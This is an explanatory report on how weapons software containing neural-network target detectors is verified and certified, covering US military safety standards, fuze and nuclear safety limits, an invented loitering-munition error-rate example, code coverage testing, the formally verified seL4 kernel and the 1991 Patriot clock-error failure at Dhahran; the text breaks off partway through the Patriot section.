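# Verifying weapons software that contains learned components: correctness, hardware faults and certification

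## What has to be shown before a weapon with a learned component is used?

A guided weapon is a missile, drone or shell that corrects its own course towards a target after launch. For decades, programmers wrote all the instructions in such a weapon's software. Some weapons now also carry a learned component, a part of the software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from data. Engineers collect pictures of tanks, trucks and empty fields, label them, and let an algorithm adjust the network's internal numbers (often millions of them) until its answers match the labels, so no programmer has to write down what a tank looks like. In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) called such parts "learning enabled components" and noted that it is difficult to understand how they reach a decision.

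Before a military uses a weapon with a learned component, someone has to decide that it works correctly often enough. Evidence for that decision can come from tests, mathematical proof, the design of the electronics, or records of how the developers worked.

The US Department of Defense has more than 300 AI projects under way. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of them, including tools that identify targets automatically. Officials on six of the ten said their teams had found risks in operational use, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. These risks are not necessarily defects, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the department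 has few people to follow up on these findings. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

### From sensor to fuze

A modern guided weapon processes information in stages. A sensor (a camera, a thermal camera or a radar) produces a stream of images or echoes. A detector searches each image for objects and gives each object a label and a score, for instance "armoured vehicle, 0.93". A tracker links the detections in successive images so that the weapon can follow one moving vehicle from frame to frame. The next stage is the engagement decision, which determines whether to attack the object. Guidance then turns the position of the chosen object into commands for the fins or rotors. The last stage is the fuze, which keeps the warhead safe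 during handling and launch and sets it off at the target.

The learned component is most often in the detector, because nobody has managed to write good rules for recognising a vehicle from any angle, in any light, or when a tree half hides it. Trackers use a conventional formula to predict where the object will be in the next frame, and a small network may help to recognise it again after it has passed behind a building. Guidance normally needs no learning. Under a common rule called proportional navigation, the weapon accelerates sideways by N × V × ω, where V is the speed at which the weapon and target approach each other, ω is the rate at which the line of sight between them turns, and N is a constant, typically between 3 and 5. Engineers can also train networks to steer, and Xiang and colleagues summarise many neural controllers, though for machines in general rather than weapons. Fuzes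 remain mostly conventional.

An error at one stage of this chain affects the later ones. If the detector labels a bus as an armoured vehicle, the tracker will follow the bus and the guidance law will deliver the warhead to it, even if both work perfectly.

Weapons differ in who makes the engagement decision. In many, an operator chooses the target and the software only proposes or tracks it. US policy reserves the term "autonomous weapon system" for one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) found this definition almost unchanged between the 2012 and 2023 versions of the policy. Autonomy and learning are separate properties. A gun that shoots down incoming rockets can select its targets by written rules alone, and a weapon with a neural network in its detector can still wait for a human to confirm. Weapons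 may increasingly combine the two, however. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, which is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing current systems.

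### Verification, validation, certification

Engineers distinguish between verification and validation. Verification means showing that a system meets its written requirements, while validation means showing that the system and the requirements themselves suit the real use.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive (3000.09) that governs these weapons in the United States, contains a requirement that shows the difference between verification and validation. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, and otherwise break off or ask the operator for input. A programmer can turn this into a test of coordinates and time, and a reviewer can verify that the code performs the test. Software that passes verification completely can still be wrong for the job, because whether the commander chose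 the right area and whether satellite positioning will work there under jamming are matters for validation.

Certification is an authority's formal decision that the evidence is sufficient for a stated use. Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before units receive them. By the second approval, the weapon must have demonstrated what the Department of Defense's official summary calls "appropriate performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, and suitability under realistic conditions". That wording sets no numerical standard, but the directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons.

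An approval covers only the terrain, weather, targets, sensors and other conditions for which somebody gathered evidence. The statement of these conditions is called the operating domain. The directive's policy section does not use this term, but the directive applies the same idea. It requires another senior review if the algorithms, missions, environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures come to differ substantially from those in the approved version. A munition approved for finding tanks in a desert is not approved for finding them in snow, even if its software is unchanged.

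Some functions need stronger evidence than others. Under the US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, set out in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a function is safety-critical if its failure leads directly to a mishap in one of the two most severe categories. The standard's definition of a mishap covers unintentional death, injury and damage, and a single death puts a mishap in the most severe category. (GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amended edition as the current one.) A false engagement, meaning an attack on a person or object that nobody meant the weapon to attack, falls within that definition. The engagement decision is therefore a safety-critical function, and so is the detector whenever the decision depends on its score.

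### Faults, errors and failures

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though people may use "bug", "error" and "failure" interchangeably when a weapon hits the wrong thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is the usual reference for these terms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

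Suppose that the training pictures for a detector included no combine harvesters. That gap is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. If a harvester then comes into view and the detector gives it a high score as an armoured vehicle, the fault has become active and produced an error. If the tracker loses the object, the error has no further effect. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system. If the tracker holds on and the weapon dives, the error has become a failure. Developers can remove the fault, or build the system so that it catches the error before it becomes a failure.

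According to the same paper, a service can fail because the system departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Verification can find departures from the specification, but finding an inadequate specification requires validation.

A fault can enter while people build the weapon or while the weapon runs, and this decides what sort of evidence is of any use. A systematic fault is an error in design, code, data or training, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. The missing harvesters are one. A random hardware fault is a physical failure in the electronics that strikes at an unpredictable time, such as a connection that cracks under vibration or a particle from space that changes a stored bit. (Enemy interference is a further problem. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 version of the directive,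 which lists jamming, spoofing and decoys beside malfunctions and coding errors as causes of failure. That list has no entry for bad training data.)

Engineers can measure the rate of random hardware faults by running thousands of identical chips and recording how many fail in how many hours. They express the result in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. They can also detect these faults by adding a second processor and comparing the outputs, because the same particle will hardly ever disturb both processors in the same way.

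Neither method applies to systematic faults. Munitions with the same network share any fault caused by a gap in its training data, and running the network again on the same image repeats the error. There is therefore no set of independent software failures from which to estimate a rate. According to the Department of Defense safety standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from past data. The standard instead bases the amount of analysis and testing on how severe the consequences of failure would be and how much control the software has.

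A systematic fault can still have a failure rate, because the weapon encounters harvesters by chance even though its response to them is not random. That rate depends on both the weapon and the place where it is used. If the munition is sent to a region with more farms, the failure rate rises even though the software is unchanged. Test results for a learned component therefore mean little without a description of the operating domain in which the tests took place.

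### A loitering munition with invented numbers

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The figures in the following example are invented.

The munition flies for 30 minutes, during which its neural network scores 200 objects that are not targets and one that is. The munition attacks the first object whose score exceeds a fixed number, the decision threshold. The military plans 10,000 flights, which adds up to 5,000 flying hours, two million scores for non-targets and 10,000 for targets. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the true target comes last and that the scores are independent of one another.

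The network can score a non-target above the threshold, which leads to a false engagement, or score the target below it, which leads to a missed target. If *p* is the chance that a single non-target passes the threshold, the chance of a false engagement in one flight is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, or roughly 200*p* when *p* is very small.

Now let the scores of non-targets scatter around 0 and the scores of targets around 6, each in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold can stand anywhere between, and the results over 10,000 flights are these:

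| Threshold | Chance that one non-target passes | False engagements | Targets judged but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 2,367 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 63 | 226 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.6 | 1,586 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.002 | 5,000 |

At a threshold of 3, the network classifies about 99.87% of all objects correctly, yet almost one attack in four hits the wrong thing because the munition encounters 200 non-targets for every target. Raising the threshold sharply reduces false engagements but lets more targets escape. At a threshold of 6, half of the targets escape.

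No setting removes both errors. The choice between them depends on how much harm each does, which is not a technical question. Over open sea with no shipping, a commander might accept a threshold of 4. Near a town, 63 false engagements could kill dozens of civilians. Missing a target also does harm if the tank goes on to fire at the troops the munition was supposed to protect. The only way to reduce both errors together is to increase the separation between the two curves, with a better sensor, better training or a longer look at each object.

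The bell curves also make the munition look better than it is, because they imply that non-targets very rarely get very high scores. A systematic fault breaks that assumption. If the network's training data included no harvesters, it may give them a score of 7. Every harvester would then pass at thresholds of 4, 5 and 6, and the failures would cluster wherever crops were being harvested. Moving the threshold helps with borderline scores, but not with errors the network makes with high confidence.

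### Three things to show

Anyone who wants to approve this munition must first show that the software does what it was specified to do. It must compare the score with the threshold correctly, stop after 30 minutes, stay inside the permitted area and keep the warhead safe until the attack. Programmers wrote this part of the software, and reviewers can check it against written requirements.

The learned model also has to do what the people who ordered it meant. The instruction "Attack only armoured vehicles" is easy to write, but the network learns what counts as an armoured vehicle from its training pictures, and no reviewer can find that definition by reading the code. The Department of Defense directive reflects this difficulty. It provides for "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of a weapon, while for AI it refers to testable requirements that implement the department's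 ethical principles.

Finally, the written software and the learned model both have to survive hardware faults. Suppose the munition stores its threshold of 5 as the binary number 101. One flipped bit can turn this into 001, which is 1. About one non-target in six now passes the threshold, so the munition will probably attack one of the first half-dozen objects it sees, even though the code is correct and the network is unchanged.

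## How low must the failure rate be?

The loitering munition in the example makes between 2,367 false engagements and almost none, depending on its threshold. A reviewer needs a limit to judge which of these results are acceptable. Engineers have set numerical limits for other kinds of weapon accident since the 1950s, but only part of their reasoning applies to target selection.

### Severity and probability

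MIL-STD-882E, the US military's safety standard, treats risk as a combination of how bad a mishap would be and how likely it is. The 2012 text divides mishaps into four severity categories. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill or totally and permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, hospitalize at least three people, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal mishaps include injuries that make someone miss a day of work, and negligible mishaps include injuries that do not.

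Likelihood has five levels, plus a sixth called "eliminated" for hazards that no longer exist. The mandatory part of the standard describes the levels mostly in words. A "remote" mishap, for instance, is unlikely but possible in the life of an item. An appendix, which is only guidance, adds example numbers. Severity and likelihood together give a risk level:

| Likelihood | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
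|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | below 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A weapon can carry risks at any of these levels, but an official with the right authority must accept each one before the weapon exposes anyone to it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the future users must also agree. A hazard that can kill someone never drops below medium, however rare it is, unless the designers remove it altogether, and training and warnings do not count as removal.

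The example numbers have no fixed unit. A programme may count mishaps per missile firing, per flight hour, per year of service or over the life of one item, as long as it documents its definition. Air Force programme offices may add numbers that suit their system but may not alter the severity categories (U.S. Air Force briefing, 2014).

### Fuzes and nuclear weapons

Limits for fuzes and nuclear warheads are more specific. A fuze arms by removing the barriers that keep its trigger from setting off the warhead. If it arms too early, it can kill the crew loading or launching the weapon. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024) lists the limits in the American fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) quotes the nuclear limits from a 1968 letter by Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for atomic energy.

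| Event | Limit | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Fuze arms before launch | 1 in 1 million | fuze |
| Fuze arms before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | fuze |
| Fuze arms before a safe distance from the crew | 1 in 1,000 | fuze |
| Nuclear detonation in normal storage and operation | 1 in 1 billion | warhead lifetime |
| Nuclear detonation in a fire, crash or similar event | 1 in 1 million | warhead exposure or accident |

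The limits on arming loosen once launch begins, but the limit on an explosion stays at one in a million until the munition has left the tube. An earlier edition of the standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, applies its limit from manufacture onward, so a fuze that spends twenty years in a depot has the same allowance as one fired after a month. According to *The One-in-One-Million Design Safety Requirement Revisited* (Gladstone, 2003), NATO's counterpart, STANAG 4187, also sets a limit of one in a million for arming between manufacture and the start of the arming sequence.

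Gladstone, who worked at Canada's defence headquarters, traced the figure to a 1965 meeting at Picatinny Arsenal, a US Army site. The participants wanted a "reasonably good chance that no deaths would occur" when troops fired the whole stockpile of an item. They reasoned that two independent safety features could each fail once in 2,500 times and together still meet a limit of one in five million, because both would fail only once in 6.25 million times (2,500 × 2,500). Gladstone noted that the one-in-a-million limit is far lower than the risks people accept elsewhere, such as the yearly chance of dying in traffic, which is about one in 10,000. He said this was because soldiers accept that the enemy will shoot at them but do not accept injury from their own weapons.

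The nuclear limits were less clear at first. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes an early Pentagon study that assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended that the yearly chance of an accidental explosion be at most one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, some agencies were calculating the chance of an explosion once an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. It was also unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or to all of them, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime.

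Walske's letter also defined what the limits apply to. The limit for normal storage and operation is one in a billion for each warhead over its lifetime. If a country had 5,000 warheads (an invented figure) exactly at that limit, the chance that any of them would ever go off in those conditions would be about five in a million. The accident limit applies to a warhead whose aircraft has already crashed or caught fire, so it doesn't include the chance of the crash or fire. A "nuclear detonation" means a nuclear yield equivalent to more than four pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT. A later Department of Defense handbook keeps both limits.

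Engineers can hardly confirm such figures by testing because, as Wolfgang points out, the tests would require far more parts than the weapons. Instead, they multiply the failure rates of separate subsystems. Two safety subsystems that each fail once in a thousand times will both fail once in a million, provided that their failures are independent. But a single accident can affect several safety mechanisms at once, as happened in 1961 when a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms in one bomb, and according to Weaver, a single switch prevented the detonation.

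To assess a fuze, analysts draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that lead to an accident, and give each fault a probability. Redington explains that, under the Army review board's guidance, they give software and microprocessor logic a failure probability of around 100%. The rest of the design then has to meet the limit, for example with a mechanical lock that opens only under the acceleration of a launch. Target recognition has no such barrier, because no spring or accelerometer can distinguish a bus from a tank. If a munition attacks without an operator's confirmation, meeting a limit on false engagements therefore depends largely on the learned component.

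### The wrong target

These limits all stop applying once someone uses the weapon as intended. The fuze limits apply only until the munition is a safe distance from the crew, and Walske's apply only until the signal that prepares the warhead for use. None of them covers a munition that a crew launches on purpose and that arms on time but then hits a bus.

No government appears to have published a maximum rate for false engagements of this kind. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not contain one. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, noted that the standard MIL-STD-882E had no guidance on machine learning, and quoted the cover letter of a 2021 draft revision, which called the existing guidance "woefully lacking".

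US Navy safety engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) considered a similar problem in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. They invented a system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to a particular person. Near the destination, a neural network takes over navigation and has to pick out the recipient among passers-by, some of whom look very similar to the recipient. The engineers classed a delivery to the wrong person as a catastrophic mishap. Under the matrix above, that makes the risk at least medium, but it doesn't determine how often such a delivery is acceptable.

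The fuze standards may change. A new revision of MIL-STD-1316 is under way, and *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) lists machine learning among the technologies that affect the standards. It also cites a July 2025 Pentagon memo that gives weapons boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones. That is hardly enough time to work out an acceptable rate of false engagements from first principles for every new drone.

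One reason for the missing figure may be that limiting false engagements reduces a weapon's effectiveness more than limiting premature arming does. A higher detection threshold reduces false engagements but always lets more targets escape. Safety switches in nuclear weapons pose a milder form of this problem, because each additional switch is one more part that can fail when the weapon is supposed to work. Weaver reports that the US Army objected on this ground to a safety device for missile warheads in the late 1950s. But a better switch can reduce accidents with little loss of reliability.

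### A failure budget for the loitering munition

Suppose the military allows one false engagement per 1,000 flights. The munition evaluates 200 non-targets in each flight, so the chance that any one of them passes the threshold may be at most 0.001 ÷ 200 = 0.000005, or one in 200,000. With the example's bell curves, this requires a threshold of about 4.4, at which the munition misses about 570 of 10,000 targets. Over the 10,000 planned flights, the limit allows ten false engagements on average. At that rate, the chance of completing all the flights without a false engagement is about 1 in 22,000.

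A false-alarm rate of 1% per object would be 2,000 times this limit. If the network's errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, of flights. Real errors are not independent, because the camera sees the same object many times. If the 200 scores came from ten views each of 20 objects, and the network always gave all ten views of an object the same result, the share of flights with a false alarm would fall to 18%, which is still about 180 times the limit.

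The choice of unit affects the munition's risk assessment under MIL-STD-882E. The table below applies the example numbers from the standard's appendix to the same munition and limit, assuming every false engagement could kill someone.

| Counted per | Rate of false engagements | Likelihood | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| object judged | 0.000005 | Remote | Serious |
| flight | 0.001 | Occasional | High |
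| flying hour | 0.002 | Occasional | High |
| 10,000 flights | 10 expected, at least one almost certain | Frequent | High |

A programme that counts per object thus gets a lower risk level without changing the weapon. Counting per flight makes more sense, because a commander decides whether to launch a munition but has no influence on how many objects it will encounter. Over a busy district with 1,000 non-targets per flight, the same network would cause five false engagements per 1,000 flights, with no change in its rate per object.

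The limit also has to cover every cause of a false engagement. If the military reserves a tenth of it for random hardware faults, those faults can cause at most one false engagement in 10,000 flights, or 5,000 flying hours. That is 200,000 FIT, counting only faults that lead to a false engagement. The learned model and the written software share the remaining nine false engagements per 10,000 flights. Even if the written software never fails, the learned model's allowance falls from 5 to 4.5 errors per million objects.

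The planners of 1965 would have considered this budget far too high. If "a reasonably good chance" of no deaths means a 90% chance of no false engagements in 10,000 flights, the rate can be at most roughly one per 100,000 flights, or one error in 20 million objects. In the example, meeting that rate would require raising the threshold to about 5.3, which would let a quarter of the targets escape.

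### Choosing the standard

One in 1,000 was an arbitrary choice. An absolute limit, like those for fuzes and warheads, has the practical advantage that engineers know it before they start. They can divide it among the parts of the weapon, and a reviewer can reject a design without comparing it with anything else.

But someone has to pick the figure, and Gladstone's explanation for the fuze limit is not a sufficient basis, because he was writing about soldiers and their own weapons. A false engagement may kill civilians, who have not agreed to risk from either side, and this is a reason for a stricter limit. A stricter limit also lets more tanks escape, though, and the balance between these harms depends on the place. A single figure for all uses would therefore be too strict in some places and too lax in others. A sensible absolute limit would apply to one operating domain and include its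 unit.

Another approach is to require that the weapon be no worse than a trained human at telling targets from non-targets. Armies already trust soldiers with this judgement, and if a machine makes fewer mistakes under the same conditions, more people will die if the soldier decides instead. The argument is strong, but applying it requires a human error rate, and the data are scarce. Armed forces investigate some mistaken attacks, so there is a partial count of errors. Correct decisions to hold fire leave few records, and nobody can calculate a rate without them. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Investigators can reconstruct such a case in detail, but they cannot learn from it how many airliners other crews had examined and left alone.

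If gunners mistake one non-target in 100,000 for a target, the munition's limit of one in 200,000 is half the human rate. If the gunners' true rate is one in a million, the same limit is five times the human rate. A reviewer who does not know the human rate to within a factor of ten cannot tell which is the case.

An army could compare gunners with the network by showing both the same recordings. The test would be worth running, but the gunners would be rested and safe, and errors in combat may have more to do with fear, haste and bad information than with eyesight. Munitions running the same network also share its faults, whereas one tired gunner's mistake doesn't make every other gunner repeat it. The two groups can therefore have the same average error rate but make very different numbers of errors on their worst days.

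Comparing the munition with the weapon it replaces avoids some of these problems. The military will often attack the tank anyway, perhaps with unguided artillery, which cannot distinguish a tank from anything else. If the munition would harm fewer bystanders for each tank it destroys, rejecting it because it fails to meet an absolute limit would lead to more harm to bystanders. Test ranges also provide good data on how far shells scatter around their aiming point.

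This comparison is weak because a new weapon changes how a military fights. Suppose the old weapon harmed bystanders in 20 of 1,000 strikes, and the munition does so in one of 1,000 flights. The munition is twenty times better per use, but if it is so cheap and convenient that the military flies it 30,000 times, it harms bystanders on 30 occasions instead of 20. Commanders may also send it to places where they would never have allowed artillery. The two weapons also fail differently. A shell that misses usually lands near the point a person chose, while the munition may attack an object several kilometres away that nobody had considered. A fair comparison would have to specify how often and where each weapon is used.

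An error rate alone is not enough to meet the legal requirements for reviewing and using a weapon. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, so reviewers need to know what it is likely to do in the circumstances its users intend. A commander must direct attacks at military targets and weigh the expected harm to civilians beforehand. An average over 10,000 flights is not enough for either task if nobody knows where the failures will occur.

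A predictable weapon can be preferable to one with a lower error rate. One version of the munition might make 20 false engagements in 10,000 flights, all against combine harvesters, while another makes ten against objects with nothing in common. A commander who knows about the harvesters can avoid nearly all of the first version's errors by keeping it away from farmland during the harvest, but has no similar precaution for the second. This works only if someone discovered the problem with harvesters before the weapon entered service. The law also sets no numerical threshold for predictability, so two reviewers with the same test results may disagree about whether a weapon is predictable enough.

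## How far can ordinary weapons software be verified?

Most of the code in the loitering munition is ordinary software that programmers wrote. Methods for checking such code are decades old, so this code is the baseline for judging a learned component.

### Sorting software by what it controls

A bug in the munition's maintenance log is a nuisance, while a bug in the engagement decision can kill. The Department of Defense safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, allocates effort accordingly. Analysts first put each software function into one of five control categories, depending on how much the software can do before someone or something else can step in:

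1. Autonomous software controls hazardous hardware, and nothing can intervene in time to prevent a mishap.
2. Semi-autonomous software also controls hazardous hardware, but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act. Displays that call for an immediate response from an operator belong here too.
3. Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
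4. Influential software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
5. The remaining software has no effect on safety.

The category and the severity of the worst mishap together give a criticality index from 1 to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
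| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigor, the minimum amount of checking required. At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing.

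If the munition attacks without an operator's confirmation, its engagement decision belongs in category 1 and gets index 1. Having an operator confirm each attack might move the decision to category 3 and index 2, and the standard would then no longer require code analysis. But category 3 is meant for systems with redundant sources of safety information. An operator who sees only a box and a score from the network has no second source, so a strict analyst would choose category 2, which still gives index 1 if a death is possible.

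A programme can skip required work if someone accepts the risk. Missing tasks at index 1 count as a high risk, and the programme manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal request to accept that risk.

The Air Force, which maintains MIL-STD-882, was considering a Revision F in 2024, after a working group found 62 gaps in the existing text. Document Center's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882 System Safety*, still lists Revision E with Change 1 as the current edition.

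### From a requirement to a line of code

MIL-STD-882E leaves most details of the checking to other documents. The best-known detailed scheme is DO-178C, a civil aviation standard that the standards body RTCA published in 2011. It is the main document that aviation authorities use to approve software in airliners, and military aircraft programmes often borrow it. It assigns software to levels from A, where a failure could cause deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the person who did the work must check it. Level D has 26 objectives, and two of them require this separation.

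Many of the objectives concern traces, which are documented links between a requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the munition, a high-level requirement might be "never attack outside the permitted area". Engineers derive from it the more detailed requirement that, before every attack, the software compares the object's coordinates with the boundary loaded at launch. A programmer writes the code for this comparison, and a tester writes tests from the requirement without relying on the code. Engineers can follow the links in both directions to find required functions that have no code and code that no requirement calls for.

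Testers then measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. Consider three lines from the munition's engagement decision:

```
attack = false;
if (score > 5 && in_area && minutes < 30)
    attack = true;
```

The symbol && means "and". Level C requires statement coverage, which means that every line must run at least once. One test with a high score, inside the area and within the time limit achieves this. Level B requires decision coverage, so the whole condition must come out both true and false, which takes two tests. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), as Hayhurst, in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explains for the previous edition of the standard. The tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result on its own:

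| Test | Score above 5 | Inside area | Under 30 minutes | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | attack |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no attack |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no attack |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no attack |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the score, so the score must have caused the different result. Verifysoft, which makes testing tools, calls such tests an independence pair on its page *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage (MC/DC)*. Tests 1 and 3 form a pair for the area, and tests 1 and 4 for the time. For a decision with ten conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination needs 1,024. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Heimdahl, 2014) reports that avionics companies use MC/DC as an exit criterion, so they cannot finish testing highly critical software until they meet it.

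If the programmer types "or" in place of the second "and", the munition will attack any object it detects in the first 30 minutes. Decision coverage can miss this mistake, because the program still gives the right result in tests where all three conditions hold or none do. Test 2 exposes it, because the munition attacks an object with a low score.

But all four tests can pass when the threshold is wrong. If the programmer writes 3 instead of 5 and the tester uses scores of 9 and 1, nothing looks amiss, although in the earlier example this change raised the number of false engagements from less than one to 2,367 in 10,000 flights. DO-178C also calls for tests close to limits, and a test with a score of 4 would reveal the error. If the written requirement itself contains the wrong threshold, however, the code, the traces and the tests will all agree with each other. (For a neural network, coverage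 of the code is nearly meaningless, because almost every picture runs through the same lines of arithmetic.)

### Why none of this gives a failure rate

Both standards prescribe work, but neither measures the result. MIL-STD-882E states that its software matrix "is not an assessment of risk", and a DO-178C software level is not a failure rate. Two teams could complete all 71 DO-178C objectives, and one could still leave twice as many faults in its code as the other.

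The standards take this approach because software faults are systematic, and how often they cause failures depends on where the weapon is used. Careful work very probably reduces the number of faults, but no accepted formula converts completed reviews into failures per flight. The munition's failure budget assumed for simplicity that the written software never fails. Meeting every objective would make this assumption more credible, but it wouldn't give reviewers a failure rate to use instead.

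### Proving code correct

A formal proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, whereas a test checks only one. Engineers describe the specification and the effect of each program instruction in the same mathematical notation, then use a computer to check a proof that the program can never do anything the specification forbids.

The most famous example of formally verified software is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls a computer's memory, which other programs can run and what they can access. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code conform to a formal specification. The proof rules out whole classes of faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Earlier testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work found another 144. The proof took about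 20 person-years, including tool development, for a program far smaller than the software of a modern combat aircraft, which has millions of lines of code.

The original proof assumed that the hardware works as described, that a few hundred lines of low-level code and the start-up code are correct, and that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, makes no mistakes. For some processors, researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the machine instructions directly. The proof still depends on the hardware, so if a particle flips a bit in the memory that holds the kernel's permissions, the hardware no longer behaves as the proof assumes. The specification is also an assumption, because the proof doesn't show whether it suits the users, which has to be established by validation.

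DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this approach on vehicles in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which began in 2012. Its teams used seL4 and other verified parts to rebuild software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Hired attackers then received access to the part of the helicopter's computer that handled the camera and tried to reach the flight controls from there. They failed because the kernel kept the programs apart, which protected the flight controls without anyone having to prove that the camera software was correct.

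In the loitering munition, such a kernel could stop a faulty image-processing program from overwriting the threshold or the boundary of the permitted area. But if the network wrongly gave a combine harvester a high score, the kernel would still pass that score on. Proving properties of the network is a separate and much harder problem.

### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defence battery at the nearby air base did not fire at the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) is the report of the official inquiry by GAO, the congressional auditor.

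After a Patriot radar detects an object, its computer predicts where the object would appear next if it were a Scud. The computer then processes only the echoes from the range gate, a limited region around that point. If the object appears inside the gate, the system treats it as a Scud and tracks it.

The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, much as one third does in decimal notation, but the computer could hold only 24 bits. Cutting off the remaining digits made every time too small by about one part in a million. The error therefore grew as long as the system stayed on:

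| Hours of operation | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

According to Army officials, the system can no longer track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

This usual account is incomplete. The computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them, and such an error is harmless. The harmful error arose when the Army adapted the software to fast ballistic missiles. Programmers added a more accurate routine for converting the time, but they did not insert it in all of the roughly half a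 dozen places where it was needed. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled.

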